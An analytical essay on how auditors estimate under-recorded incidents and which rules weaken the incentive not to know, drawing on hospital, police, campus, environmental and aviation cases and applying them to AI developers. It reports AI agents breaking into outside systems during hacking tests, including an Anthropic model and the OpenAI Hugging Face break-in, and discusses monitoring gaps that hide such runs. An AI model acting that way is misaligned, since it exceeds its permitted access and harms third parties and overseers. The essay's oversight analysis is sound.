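Suppose a developer's internal log has 60 incidents for one year. An independent review finds 40, and 24 of those are also in the log. The log therefore holds 24 / 40, or 60 per cent, of the incidents that the review found. If it holds the same share of all incidents, then the total is 60 × 40 / 24 = 100. The two lists together contain 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 different incidents, so an estimated 24 are in neither. (It is a coincidence that 24 are also in both.)

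The formula assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second list. This is often false, because some incidents are easy for everyone to see. Suppose there were really 200 incidents. In 40 the agent crashed a server, and in 160 it quietly read a file it should not have opened. The log records 90 per cent of the crashes and 15 per cent of the quiet incidents, or 36 + 24 = 60. The review finds 60 per cent of the crashes and 10 per cent of the quiet incidents, or 24 + 16 = 40. On average the lists will share 21.6 crashes and 2.4 quiet incidents, or 24 in all. These are the same three counts as before, so the formula again gives 100, which is half the true number.

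Boden and Ozonoff (2008), in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, used the method on injuries that kept workers off work in six American states from 1998 to 2001. One list came from workers' compensation claims, and the other from a government survey based on the injury logs that employers keep for OSHA. In Wisconsin, after scaling up from a sample of employers, they counted 176,799 injuries in the compensation system, 152,069 in the survey and 111,484 in both. The formula gives about 241,000 injuries, with about 24,000 on neither list. Across the six states, they estimated that the compensation systems missed over 180,000 injuries and the survey missed almost 340,000, including about 69,000 that both missed.

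Boden and Ozonoff expected these figures to be too low. The same employee may fill in both forms, and an injury that a worker never mentions to a supervisor will rarely reach either list. They couldn't measure how strongly the lists were linked from the two lists alone, so they tried several values. If the odds that an injury reached the compensation system were five times as high when it was also in the survey, the survey would have missed more than 610,000 injuries. The original estimate is therefore best read as a minimum. It also doesn't show why injuries went unrecorded. Some employers may have feared an inspection, but others may not have known the rules, or may have learned of an injury after they had returned the form.

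Poor matching has the opposite effect. If the auditor in the first example fails to recognise four of the shared incidents because the two lists describe them differently, the overlap falls to 20 and the estimate rises to 120. Boden and Ozonoff had to match records from companies that filed compensation claims for the whole firm but answered the survey for only some of their sites. An earlier study of Michigan handled this problem differently and estimated that the survey captured only 32 per cent of injuries, against 51 to 76 per cent in the six states Boden and Ozonoff studied. They could not tell how much of the gap came from the difference in method.

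Comparisons between groups can be more reliable than totals if the bias is similar in each group. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* found 82,949 injuries in two registers and estimated that another 13,522 were in neither. The missing share was 22.6 per cent for workers in precarious jobs and 15 per cent for those in standard jobs.

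Combining more lists also helps to find missing records, even of deaths. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* combined four Norwegian registers and found 246 fatal work injuries, 44 per cent more than the labour inspectorate had registered.

### Looking harder at a sample of cases

An auditor can also investigate a sample of cases much more thoroughly than the organisation did, then check how many of the events she finds are in its records. Hospitals suit this method because every patient has a chart, whether or not anything went wrong.

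Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, reviewed the charts of 795 patients at three large American hospitals with well-established safety programmes. Trained reviewers looked for "triggers", such as an abnormal laboratory result or a dose of an antidote, and checked whether the treatment had harmed the patient. A doctor then checked their conclusions. The chart review found 354 harmful events, while a standard computer search of the hospitals' diagnosis codes found 35 and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found four.

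Those three counts add up to the paper's total of 393, so either no two methods found the same event or the researchers credited each event to only one method. In the second case, staff may have reported more than four events. But a separate check at one hospital supports the main finding. A team there examined everything on file about the same patients and found that the chart review had identified 95 per cent of those who had suffered harm, while voluntary reporting had identified none.

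Classen and colleagues defined harm broadly. They did not assess whether the events were preventable, and 227 of the 393 fell into the mildest category. Staff may have had no duty to report many of these. All the researchers had ties to the institute that developed the trigger method and partly funded the study.

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) had no such stake in the method. Its *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) used 302 harmful events that doctors had already identified in a random sample of Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Investigators asked the hospitals whether their incident systems contained these events and received answers about 293. The systems contained 40 of them, or an estimated 14 per cent nationally, and only two of the 18 events that had killed or permanently disabled a patient.

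Hospital administrators said that staff probably did not regard most of the missing events as reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious mistake. These made up 62 per cent of all events, and another 25 per cent went unreported even though staff usually reported events of that kind. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample, but only one of 17 events involving catheters. This pattern suggests habit and confusion more than concealment, although administrators had a reason to prefer an innocent explanation. Some hospitals may also have failed to hand over reports they held, because two years had passed or because they feared being sued, so staff may have reported more than 14 per cent of events.

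HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* repeated the exercise with more recent patients and found that hospitals had captured about half of the harm events. TechTarget described this as an improvement, but this rate and the earlier one are not directly comparable because the later study also counted events that hospitals had found through other surveillance, such as reviewing charts. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* then examined the 94 captured events and found that hospitals were required to report 15 of them to outside authorities and had reported five.

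This method's main weakness is that its result depends on the reviewers. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools* (Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues, 2022), a systematic review of studies that used triggers, notes that reported rates of harm vary widely. A broad definition of harm will make any hospital's records look incomplete. Reviewers also miss harm that nobody wrote in the chart.

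### Counts that rise during an audit

If an organisation records more events while inspectors are watching and fewer after they leave, it probably failed to record some before they arrived. Corey Rayburn Yung, a law professor at the University of Kansas, looked for this pattern in *Concealing Campus Sexual Assault* (2015). A federal law, the Clery Act, requires American universities to publish counts of crimes on campus, and the Department of Education audits some of the universities.

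According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *KU professor's research suggests on-campus sex assault vastly underreported*, Yung studied 269 universities with at least 10,000 students, 31 of which the department had audited since 2001. Reported sexual assaults at the audited universities rose by about 44 per cent during the audits, then fell back to roughly the earlier level.

If a university normally reports 100 assaults but reports 144 during an audit, it normally leaves out 44 of the 144, or 31 per cent, assuming the audited count is complete. Some news reports wrongly described the 44 per cent increase as under-reporting of 44 per cent.

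A rise during an audit can have other causes, such as more victims coming forward or an increase in crime generally. Campus Safety Magazine's *Study Shows Colleges Continue to Underreport Sexual Assault* (2015) explains that these audits attract little attention, so they were unlikely to prompt more victims to come forward. Security Magazine reports that the same universities' figures for aggravated assault, robbery and burglary showed no similar increase, as might be expected if crime in general had risen.

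Yung's comparison deals less well with how some audits begin, since the department can open one at random or in response to a particular event. If a sudden increase in sexual assaults led to some of the audits, the count would have been high that year and lower afterwards even with perfect recording. Staff under audit may also count doubtful cases that they would have been right to leave out. And not every university showed a rise. The study is good evidence that audits coincide with higher counts of recorded assaults, but weaker evidence of how many assaults any one university left out.

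The fall after the audits suggests that they had no lasting effect. Yung told the American Psychological Association (2015) that universities the department had fined went on to behave much like those it had not fined.

### From the first call to the official record

The police in England and Wales log a report from the public before anyone decides whether to record a crime. Inspectors can therefore begin with the first contact and trace each case forward, as a financial auditor traces customer orders to the ledger. The police inspectorate, HMIC, did this in all 43 forces for *Crime Recording Making the Victim Count* (2014).

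The inspectors traced 6,880 reported crimes and found that the police had failed to record 19 per cent of them, equivalent to over 800,000 crimes a year. The share was 26 per cent for sexual offences and 33 per cent for violence. They also examined 3,246 decisions to cancel a recorded crime and judged 664 of them wrong, including more than 200 in rape cases.

Tracing also shows where records disappear. The police cancelled only about 3 per cent of recorded crimes, and 96 per cent of the records that inspectors checked were classified correctly. Far more crimes were therefore lost at the first step, when an officer or call handler did not create a record. An audit that started from the recorded crimes would have missed these losses.

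HMIC looked for proof that officers had manipulated the figures to meet targets and found relatively little. It mainly blamed weak supervision and poor knowledge of the rules. But several forces admitted that pressure to perform had distorted their recording in the past. According to Public Sector Executive, 39 per cent of the staff who made recording decisions reported performance and other pressures in an HMIC survey. Nobody who made such an allegation supplied firm evidence, so the audit does little to explain why records were missing, though it is a strong measure of how many were.

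The national figure is more reliable than the figures for individual forces. The inspectors checked an average of 160 reports per force, so a rate of 19 per cent for one force has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Tracing also misses crimes that nobody reported to the police. A force that failed to log its calls could look better than one that logged them all, because inspectors would find fewer of its unrecorded crimes.

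### Thresholds, gaps and unusual ratios

Some tests need only the organisation's own records. If serious consequences begin at a threshold, such as the 30-day limit for reporting hospital suspensions, an auditor can look for too many cases just below it and too few just above it. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2014) found a suspicious break of this kind in the pollution readings of about half the Chinese cities studied, at the level that separated an officially good day from a bad one.

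Suppose a developer scores its incidents from 0 to 10 and reports those scoring 7 or more to its board. In one year, staff score 40 incidents at 5, 48 at 6, 12 at 7 and 20 at 8. A steady decline from 40 to 20 would have put about 33 incidents at 6 and 27 at 7, so staff may have given a 6 to about 15 incidents that should have received a 7. But the scoring guide might reserve 7 for incidents in which customer data left the company, which may be rare. An organisation can also stay below a limit without hiding anything, as when a developer avoids California's law by stopping a model's training just short of 10^26 operations.

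The timing of gaps can also suggest that records are missing, as with the pollution monitors that stopped around pollution alerts. If a developer's network monitor is off for 5 per cent of the time, chance alone would put about one in 20 hacking tests in those periods. If four out of ten tests fell in them, the probability of at least that many by chance would be about one in 1,000. The auditor would still have to rule out a technical cause. Logging software can lose entries when many processes write at once, so large tests may themselves cause the gaps. She could check whether equally large tests of harmless skills produce as many gaps. She should also choose in advance which monitors and dates to examine, because anyone who tries enough combinations will find a striking coincidence.

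Another test compares the number of minor events with the number of serious ones. In the hospital charts that Classen and colleagues reviewed, 328 events fell into the two mildest categories and 26 into the three most serious, a ratio of about 13 to one. The four voluntary reports were split evenly between the two groups. Four reports are too few to prove anything, but a hospital with an even split over a long record would probably be missing many of its minor events. The expected ratio varies, though, and will be lower at a hospital that treats very ill patients or prevents minor errors well.

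A very low incident rate can be a sign of missing records. American nursing homes report their residents' falls, and a government website publishes the rates. A fall that puts a resident in hospital also leaves records outside the home. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* examined such falls and found that the homes with the lowest published rates were the least likely to have reported them. Investigators needed the outside records to establish this, because a low rate alone could also mean that a home was careful.

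### How well these methods suit AI developers

Boden and Ozonoff had data on hundreds of thousands of injuries. There are only a few frontier developers, and each has disclosed at most a few dozen serious incidents, so capture-recapture estimates would be very unstable. For example, if a log lists six serious incidents, a review finds four, and two appear in both, the estimated total is 12. The estimate would be eight with three matches and 24 with one, and the formula gives no answer if there are no matches.

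Anthropic's searches of its own transcripts illustrate another difficulty, because they were far from independent. The July search found three incidents. Anthropic came across a fourth in August, and a larger search then found the same four. The formula gives 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which implies that nothing is missing. But an AI system did much of the reviewing both times, and Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it ran the larger search. Both searches could have missed an unfamiliar kind of break-in.

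Comparing two lists of public reports is no better for estimating how many events are missing. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 602 candidate reports of events involving AI agents and merged the duplicates, leaving 487 records. They warn that the duplicates cannot reveal how many events nobody disclosed or found, because the sources overlap and are not a random sample. For example, a news site's report may match a company's blog post only because the journalist read the post.

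The registry's ratio of minor to serious events also looks odd. Of its 92 failures with no attacker involved, 87 caused real harm. Near misses are probably much more common in practice. Kumar and colleagues note that people seldom report when a safeguard worked, so most near misses never reach the public. Developers may still have them in their internal records, so the ratio is evidence about disclosure, not under-recording.

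Deeper review and tracing are more promising, because an auditor can use them at a single company. But serious incidents are too rare to appear reliably in a small random sample. Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first searched were part of an incident, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including one. An auditor could instead look for minor breaches, such as an agent opening a file outside its task. If 2 per cent of runs contain one, 1,000 transcripts should include about 20, and the auditor can check how many of those are in the incident log.

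The auditor would then have to decide whether staff record serious incidents at the same rate as minor ones. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that, in the later hospital study, severe events were no more likely to be captured than temporary harm. The same may not be true of AI developers, whose staff may take a break-in much more seriously than a misplaced file. Seeded events that imitate serious incidents could help test this.

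Rapid change weakens comparisons over time the most. A developer may replace its model, tools and monitors within a few months, so a rise in recorded incidents during an audit could mean that the new model misbehaves more. An auditor could reduce this problem by rerunning the old model on the same tasks, or by auditing some teams while leaving comparable teams alone. She could also follow Yung and track a count that the audit should not affect, such as ordinary software crashes.

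Threshold tests are of little use with California's legal definition, because a developer may go years without an incident that comes close to meeting it. Internal severity scores would provide more cases if the scoring rules stayed the same for long enough. A developer that expects a test of its ratios or thresholds can also prepare for it, for example by opening dozens of trivial tickets to give its log a normal share of minor incidents. Those tickets would not help if the auditor traced each alert from the monitoring system to the log.

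## Which rules weaken the incentive to know less?

Finding missing records does not change a company's reasons for leaving them out. Lawmakers can try to change those reasons by protecting people who look for problems and report them, by requiring companies to create and keep evidence, or by penalizing companies that have none. Researchers have mostly studied protection, in aviation and pollution control.

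### Confidential reporting in Danish aviation

Danish pilots once reported safety problems voluntarily. In 1997 a freedom of information request forced the country's aviation authority to reveal what some of the reports said. In 1998 the authority received half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by one of its directors (Christensen, 2007). Air traffic controllers also kept quiet about aircraft that had come too close together, because they feared punishment, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024).

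In 2001 the Danish parliament unanimously changed the law to require pilots, controllers and mechanics to report such events. They can be fined if they don't. In return, nobody may prosecute or discipline them over an event they reported within 72 hours. The reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, and revealing who wrote one is an offence. The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. *Just culture*, from the Finnish regulator Traficom, describes similar limits in current European rules.

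Pilots' reports rose by more than 75 per cent in the first two years of Denmark's reporting system, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The aviation authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, about a quarter of them from air traffic control. Christensen gives an average of about 3,700 a year up to March 2007, so the increase lasted.

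The rise may have been partly a recovery. If reports had fallen from 100 to 50 after 1997 and stayed there, a rise of 75 per cent would have brought them only to about 88. The law introduced the duty to report, the secrecy and the immunity together, so the rise cannot show which of them mattered most. The earlier fall is better evidence about secrecy, because reporting was voluntary both before and after it.

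The Danish law also makes it risky for a controller not to report a mistake. When the mistake brings two aircraft too close together, the pilot must report it, and the controller is protected only if he reports it too. An engineer at an AI developer rarely has a counterpart who must report the same mistake. The nearest equivalent is the European rule that requires a deployer to report when the provider does not respond.

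Denmark's law protects individuals, not companies. A similar law for AI would help the engineer who spots a strange address in a transcript and is tempted to close the firewall rule without opening a ticket. It would help her employer less, because the company could still face lawsuits and bad press.

### Privilege and reduced fines for environmental audits

American factories often audit their own compliance with pollution laws. In the early 1990s some companies told regulators about illegal emissions they had found themselves, and regulators fined them heavily. More than 20 states then passed laws to encourage these audits. Privilege laws keep audit documents out of court and away from regulators, while immunity laws waive penalties for violations that a company finds, discloses and corrects.

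The EPA opposed these laws and adopted its own policy in 1995, which Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) describe in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*. One part of an EPA fine reflects how serious the violation was, and the other recovers what the company saved by breaking the rules. The EPA waives all of the first part if the company found the violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it within 21 days of discovery and corrected it within 60. It waives 75 per cent of that part if the company found the violation some other way. Repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm don't qualify.

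The state laws do not seem to have led to more audits. *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws* (Stoner and Miller, 1999) reports a survey of 988 factories. In states with an audit law, 78 per cent of factories carried out audits, compared with 80 per cent in states with neither a law nor a policy. Over four years the share had risen by four percentage points in the first group and seven in the second, but the difference was not statistically significant. The share of factories that had ever disclosed a violation found in an audit was 28 or 29 per cent in every group of states.

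The EPA employed Stoner and Miller and paid for the survey, although it did not design the questions. Only 41 per cent of the factories approached took part, and those that audit may have been more willing to answer. But *Fostering Regulatory Compliance* (Khanna and Widyawati, 2011) also found that the laws had no significant effect on auditing.

The evidence is mixed on whether the laws led to cleaner factories. Khanna and Widyawati found worse compliance with air pollution rules in states with privilege laws. Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003 and found that privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it. They attribute the reductions to more auditing, but they measured pollution and inspections, not audits. It is also uncertain whether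 audits improve compliance. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2012), in *Firm Decision-making Structure and Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, describe one study in which factories of companies with audit programmes complied better with air rules, and another in which audits had no significant long-term effect on how factories handled hazardous waste.

The EPA pointed to the thousands of violations that companies had disclosed under its policy. Pfaff and Sanchirico found that 91.5 per cent of these were failures to report or keep records, compared with 17 per cent of the violations that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The telephone company GTE, for example, disclosed 511 failures to tell the authorities about batteries containing acid. The fines for self-reported violations would also have been smaller even without the discount.

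Companies may have disclosed paperwork errors but hidden their leaks or quietly fixed them. The policy also excluded some of the most serious violations. Whichever explanation is right, a similar policy for AI developers could attract hundreds of reports about late forms and very few about escaped agents.

Inspections seem to have a stronger effect. In the survey, 90 per cent of factories that audited said a very important reason for doing so was to find violations before an inspector did. In 1996 the EPA wrote to 22 small steel mills in the Midwest, offering reduced penalties for violations they disclosed and warning that inspections would begin the next year. Twelve disclosed violations. The EPA had no comparison group, so some of the 12 might have come forward without the warning.

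Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed a more precise remedy in earlier work: reduce a fine only to the extent that the regulator relied on the company's own audit. This would solve the problem in Arlen's model. There, a firm that monitors its employees prevents four of ten crimes, but its fines rise from 2 to 3 because the authorities use its records against it. Without those records, the authorities would have found a fifth of the remaining six crimes. If the firm is fined only for these, it pays 1.2 and monitoring is worthwhile. However, it is hard to work out what a regulator would have found without the company's help.

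### The amnesty for chemical studies

By 1990 the EPA suspected that many chemical companies had broken their duty to report substantial risks. Some had used their own "weight-of-the-evidence" assessments to dismiss tumours or birth defects in animal tests. Companies replied that the high penalties for late reports discouraged anyone from searching old files.

The EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) required companies that signed up to search their files and pay $15,000 for each late study involving effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million per company. At $6,000 each, a company reached that limit with its 167th study and could submit the rest at no further charge, so companies with the most late studies had little reason to stop partway. If the EPA later decided that a company should have submitted a study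 it had left out, the ordinary penalties applied, which encouraged companies to send in doubtful cases.

Companies submitted thousands of studies, so the EPA's amnesty programme worked well for evidence that they had created and kept but had misclassified or never sent. It could not recover studies that nobody had done. The EPA rightly called it a one-time offer, because a company that expects another amnesty can wait for it before reporting.

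In a revision published that spring, the EPA also said it would look favourably on requests for more time from companies with many records to review, but not from those that had started late (EPA, 1991). It would also look unfavourably on requests from companies that had submitted nothing by the deadline for requesting an extension.

### Can protection hide wrongdoing?

Environmental groups objected that privilege and immunity let polluters escape accountability. A company could put an embarrassing finding in an audit report and refuse to show it to anyone. Guerrero and Innes's result for sweeping immunity supports part of this objection, because a company that faces no penalty has less reason to prevent a violation.

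Legislators can answer much of the objection by protecting a company's analysis while letting the regulator see the facts. State privilege laws already do some of this. According to Guerrero and Innes, privilege does not cover documents that also appear in reports required by other laws, and it typically lapses if the company fails to correct the violation diligently. A law on AI incidents could give the regulator access to the transcript, the network logs and the list of affected systems, but bar anyone from using the engineers' explanations and recommendations to set a penalty or win a lawsuit. Lawyers would then have less reason to tell forensic firms to leave recommendations out of their reports.

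The line between fact and opinion is not always clear. Lawyers could call "this server was vulnerable" an opinion, for example. A law would work better if it listed the facts a company must hand over. It would also need a separate duty to collect those facts, because otherwise a company could protect itself by collecting fewer.

Protecting reports does little for a company that has accidentally lost its records, because it has less to report. The law could also protect companies that promptly report the loss. Evans and colleagues explain that in Michigan, a factory that wants immunity for what an audit finds must tell the state about the audit in advance. An AI law could offer immunity for evaluation findings on the same condition. If the results later disappeared, the regulator would at least know that the company had planned the evaluation.

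### Requiring companies to create and keep evidence

Federal law required Missouri's rock-crushing plants to test their dust emissions, but the EPA found that most had never done so. Many of the plants belonged to small companies with no environmental staff. Working with the industry's trade association, the agency gave companies three months to come forward, run the tests and pay a reduced penalty. Forty-five companies reported violations at 70 plants and paid about $20,000 each on average, according to Stoner and Miller. All of them completed the tests. The EPA pursued the companies that had not come forward, and the last of these cases ended in 1997 with a penalty of about $400,000.

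This is some of the best evidence on tests that nobody had run. Without a legal duty to test, the companies would have had no violation to admit. But the duty had achieved little until the EPA began to enforce it, which required finding the plants and knowing which test each one had to run. An AI regulator would similarly need a list of models and a minimum set of tests for each.

The main chemicals law still sets no such minimum for new products, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *The Toxic Substances Control Act Frequently Asked Questions*, but the EPA has been able to order tests directly since 2016. Testing everything is expensive. According to EDF's *Industry to Test 2,800 Major Chemicals for Health, Environmental Effects*, the industry expected to spend $500 million to $700 million testing 2,800 chemicals in its voluntary programme of the late 1990s.

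Minimum logging and retention requirements deal with evidence that an organisation never records or fails to keep. The retention period has to be long enough for someone to notice a problem. Anthropic discovered in August 2026 that one of its models had broken into outside systems in January. If the logs had been kept for only six months, the European Union's minimum for high-risk systems, they could already have been gone. Longer periods cost more and leave more personal data for an intruder to steal, so it makes sense to keep logs from hacking tests longer than logs from ordinary customer chats.

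A company that loses logs in a crash has broken a retention rule just as much as one that deleted them on purpose, but the penalties don't have to be the same. A regulator could require the first company to report the gap, repair the software and repeat any tests it can, and could fine it if the same fault happened again. This gives companies a reason to detect their own logging failures, but only if they are better off reporting a failure than keeping quiet about it.

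### Making missing evidence costly

Under HIPAA, the American health-privacy rules, hospitals must tell patients about breaches of their data. Since 2013, any forbidden use or disclosure of unencrypted patient data has counted as a breach unless the hospital shows a low probability that the data were compromised. To show this, it must consider at least what the data were, who may have obtained them, whether that person actually acquired or viewed them, and how far it has reduced the risk.

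Suppose intruders get into the servers of two hospitals, each holding 5,000 patients' records. One hospital has detailed logs showing that the intruders never opened the records, so it may not have to notify anyone. The other deleted its logs and cannot show this, so it has to write to all 5,000 patients. If hospitals only had to report breaches they could confirm, the second hospital would not have had to notify its patients.

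Zhao's auditor, who has only the company's own log, must call a claim of full compliance "undecidable". Even when she can't find out what happened, a presumption settles who bears the consequences of not knowing. That can be hard on a hospital that lost its logs in a fire, because the rule depends on what the hospital can show, regardless of why it can't show more. The consequence is fairly mild, though, since the hospital has to warn people who may be at risk but isn't guilty of anything on the presumption alone.

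A presumption also needs a trigger, and a hospital that never notices an intruder has nothing to explain. HIPAA partly addresses this by treating a breach as discovered on the day the hospital would have known about it with reasonable diligence. An AI rule could use a trigger that is easier to establish, such as the fact that a hacking test ran on a machine with internet access. If the developer could not produce the transcript or network log, it would have to report the run as a possible break-in.

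American courts put more weight on intent. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party should have kept electronic information for a lawsuit but lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and the information can't be replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to make up for the harm. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the missing information was unfavourable, or decide the case against the party that lost it, only after finding that the party intended to keep the information from its opponent. Carelessness isn't enough for these penalties, because a careless party may have lost evidence that would have helped it.

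The penalty for failing to keep records can depend on the judge, as two cases against Google show. By default, Google deleted many internal chats after 24 hours, and it left employees to decide whether to save them during lawsuits. In 2023, the judge in an antitrust case brought by Epic Games told the jury it could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google, and the jury found for Epic. In 2024, the judge in the government's case over Google's search business criticised the same practice but imposed no sanction, because a sanction would not have changed his decision on liability.

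Rule 37(e) is lenient when information is lost innocently, but it doesn't apply to most under-recording. It covers only information that existed, and the duty to keep it usually begins when a lawsuit becomes reasonably foreseeable. The hypothetical Developer B, which deletes its transcripts every Friday, could keep deleting them until it had reason to expect a claim.

### Proposals for AI

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 borrow from all of these approaches. The table shows which of the five points of loss each could address: nobody looks, nobody writes the event down, someone misclassifies it, nobody keeps the record, or the company doesn't send it.

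| Proposal | Losses it could reduce | What could still go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports of severe incidents, with a voluntary anonymous database for others | Misclassifying, not sending | Events that nobody looked for |
| Duty to share information after unexpected events in evaluations | Misclassifying, not sending | Events that nobody looked for or wrote down |
| Reports on a fixed schedule | Not sending; not looking, if the law sets minimum tests | Tests outside the minimum |
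| Whistleblower protection | Not writing down, not sending; sometimes not looking | Anything no employee noticed |
| Insurers' demands for forensic reports | Not writing down, not keeping | Incidents that lead to no large claim |
| Government approval before release | Not looking, not sending | Tests of models used only internally |
| Government evaluators inside companies | Not looking, not writing down, misclassifying | Work the evaluators cannot see |

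*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends mandatory disclosure for severe AI incidents and a voluntary, anonymised database for the rest, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. Denmark's experience suggests that the voluntary database would need strong legal secrecy, since reports there halved after one forced release. Anonymity is also harder to provide in AI than in aviation. A report from one of thousands of pilots may not identify anyone, but there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one had lost control of an agent.

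Arnold and Llerena (*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026) think state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, partly because it is unclear whether the break-in demonstrated increased catastrophic risk. They point out that a government often needs the report to judge that. They would base the duty to report on how much outsiders could learn from an event, so unexpected behaviour, advanced hacking ability or a failed safeguard could each be enough. A company could send a short notice first and a full report once it had dealt with the problem.

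This would leave engineers less room to misclassify an event, but it would also make each discovery more burdensome, which on its own gives a developer a reason to monitor less. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in duties that apply only when a company carries out a risk assessment. They write that a company has an incentive to skip the assessment or do it less rigorously unless the law sets minimum requirements for it. They suggest letting companies combine and anonymise their reports, so that no company is worse off for having looked carefully.

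They also favour periodic reports, partly because a deadline on release day encourages rushed tests. A fixed schedule also makes a missing report easy to spot. But unless the rules require minimum tests, a company can still file on time and report that it made no assessments. Arnold and Llerena also want regulators to have investigative powers, which would let them look into such a report.

Whistleblowers can tell auditors about tests that managers turned down, which leave little other evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended protections for whistleblowers and safe harbours for outside evaluators. A dispute at OpenAI suggests that employees who communicate with outside evaluators may fall outside both protections. The company dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.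 One of the three was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, he said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. OpenAI says that all three broke its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

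The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. California's law protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but it does not list outside evaluators. An employee who answers an evaluator's question too fully may therefore have to rely on other laws for protection. Legislators could close this gap by protecting what staff tell an approved auditor, while still letting companies punish people who leak trade secrets to anyone else.

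Insurers could demand evidence without any new law. Trout and colleagues, who include several insurance executives, want insurers to encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. This would reverse the practice in cyber insurance, where lawyers often keep insurers from receiving anything in writing. A company that had to write such a report might fear that opponents in court could obtain it, so the condition would work best alongside a law that protects the analysis. The largest developers may also choose to bear their own losses rather than buy insurance, and an incident that costs nobody much money, like the one at the logistics firm, would never lead to a major claim.

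Three major federal proposals, none of them law, would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. If the regulator refused to approve models without good test results, a developer that skipped a test couldn't release its model, which would probably be a much stronger incentive to test than California's $1 million fine. The incentive would be weaker for a model that the developer never planned to release, such as one used only for internal research. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards, so its effect on testing would depend heavily on what the regulator asked for.

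The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could ask for tests that managers would prefer to avoid, read transcripts that nobody else had opened, and keep their own notes. They would help most if they had access to the job scheduler and network logs, because otherwise they would see only the tests that the company chose to show them. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give developers more reason to find flaws early. But liability does little if victims can't trace the harm to a developer because it kept too few logs.
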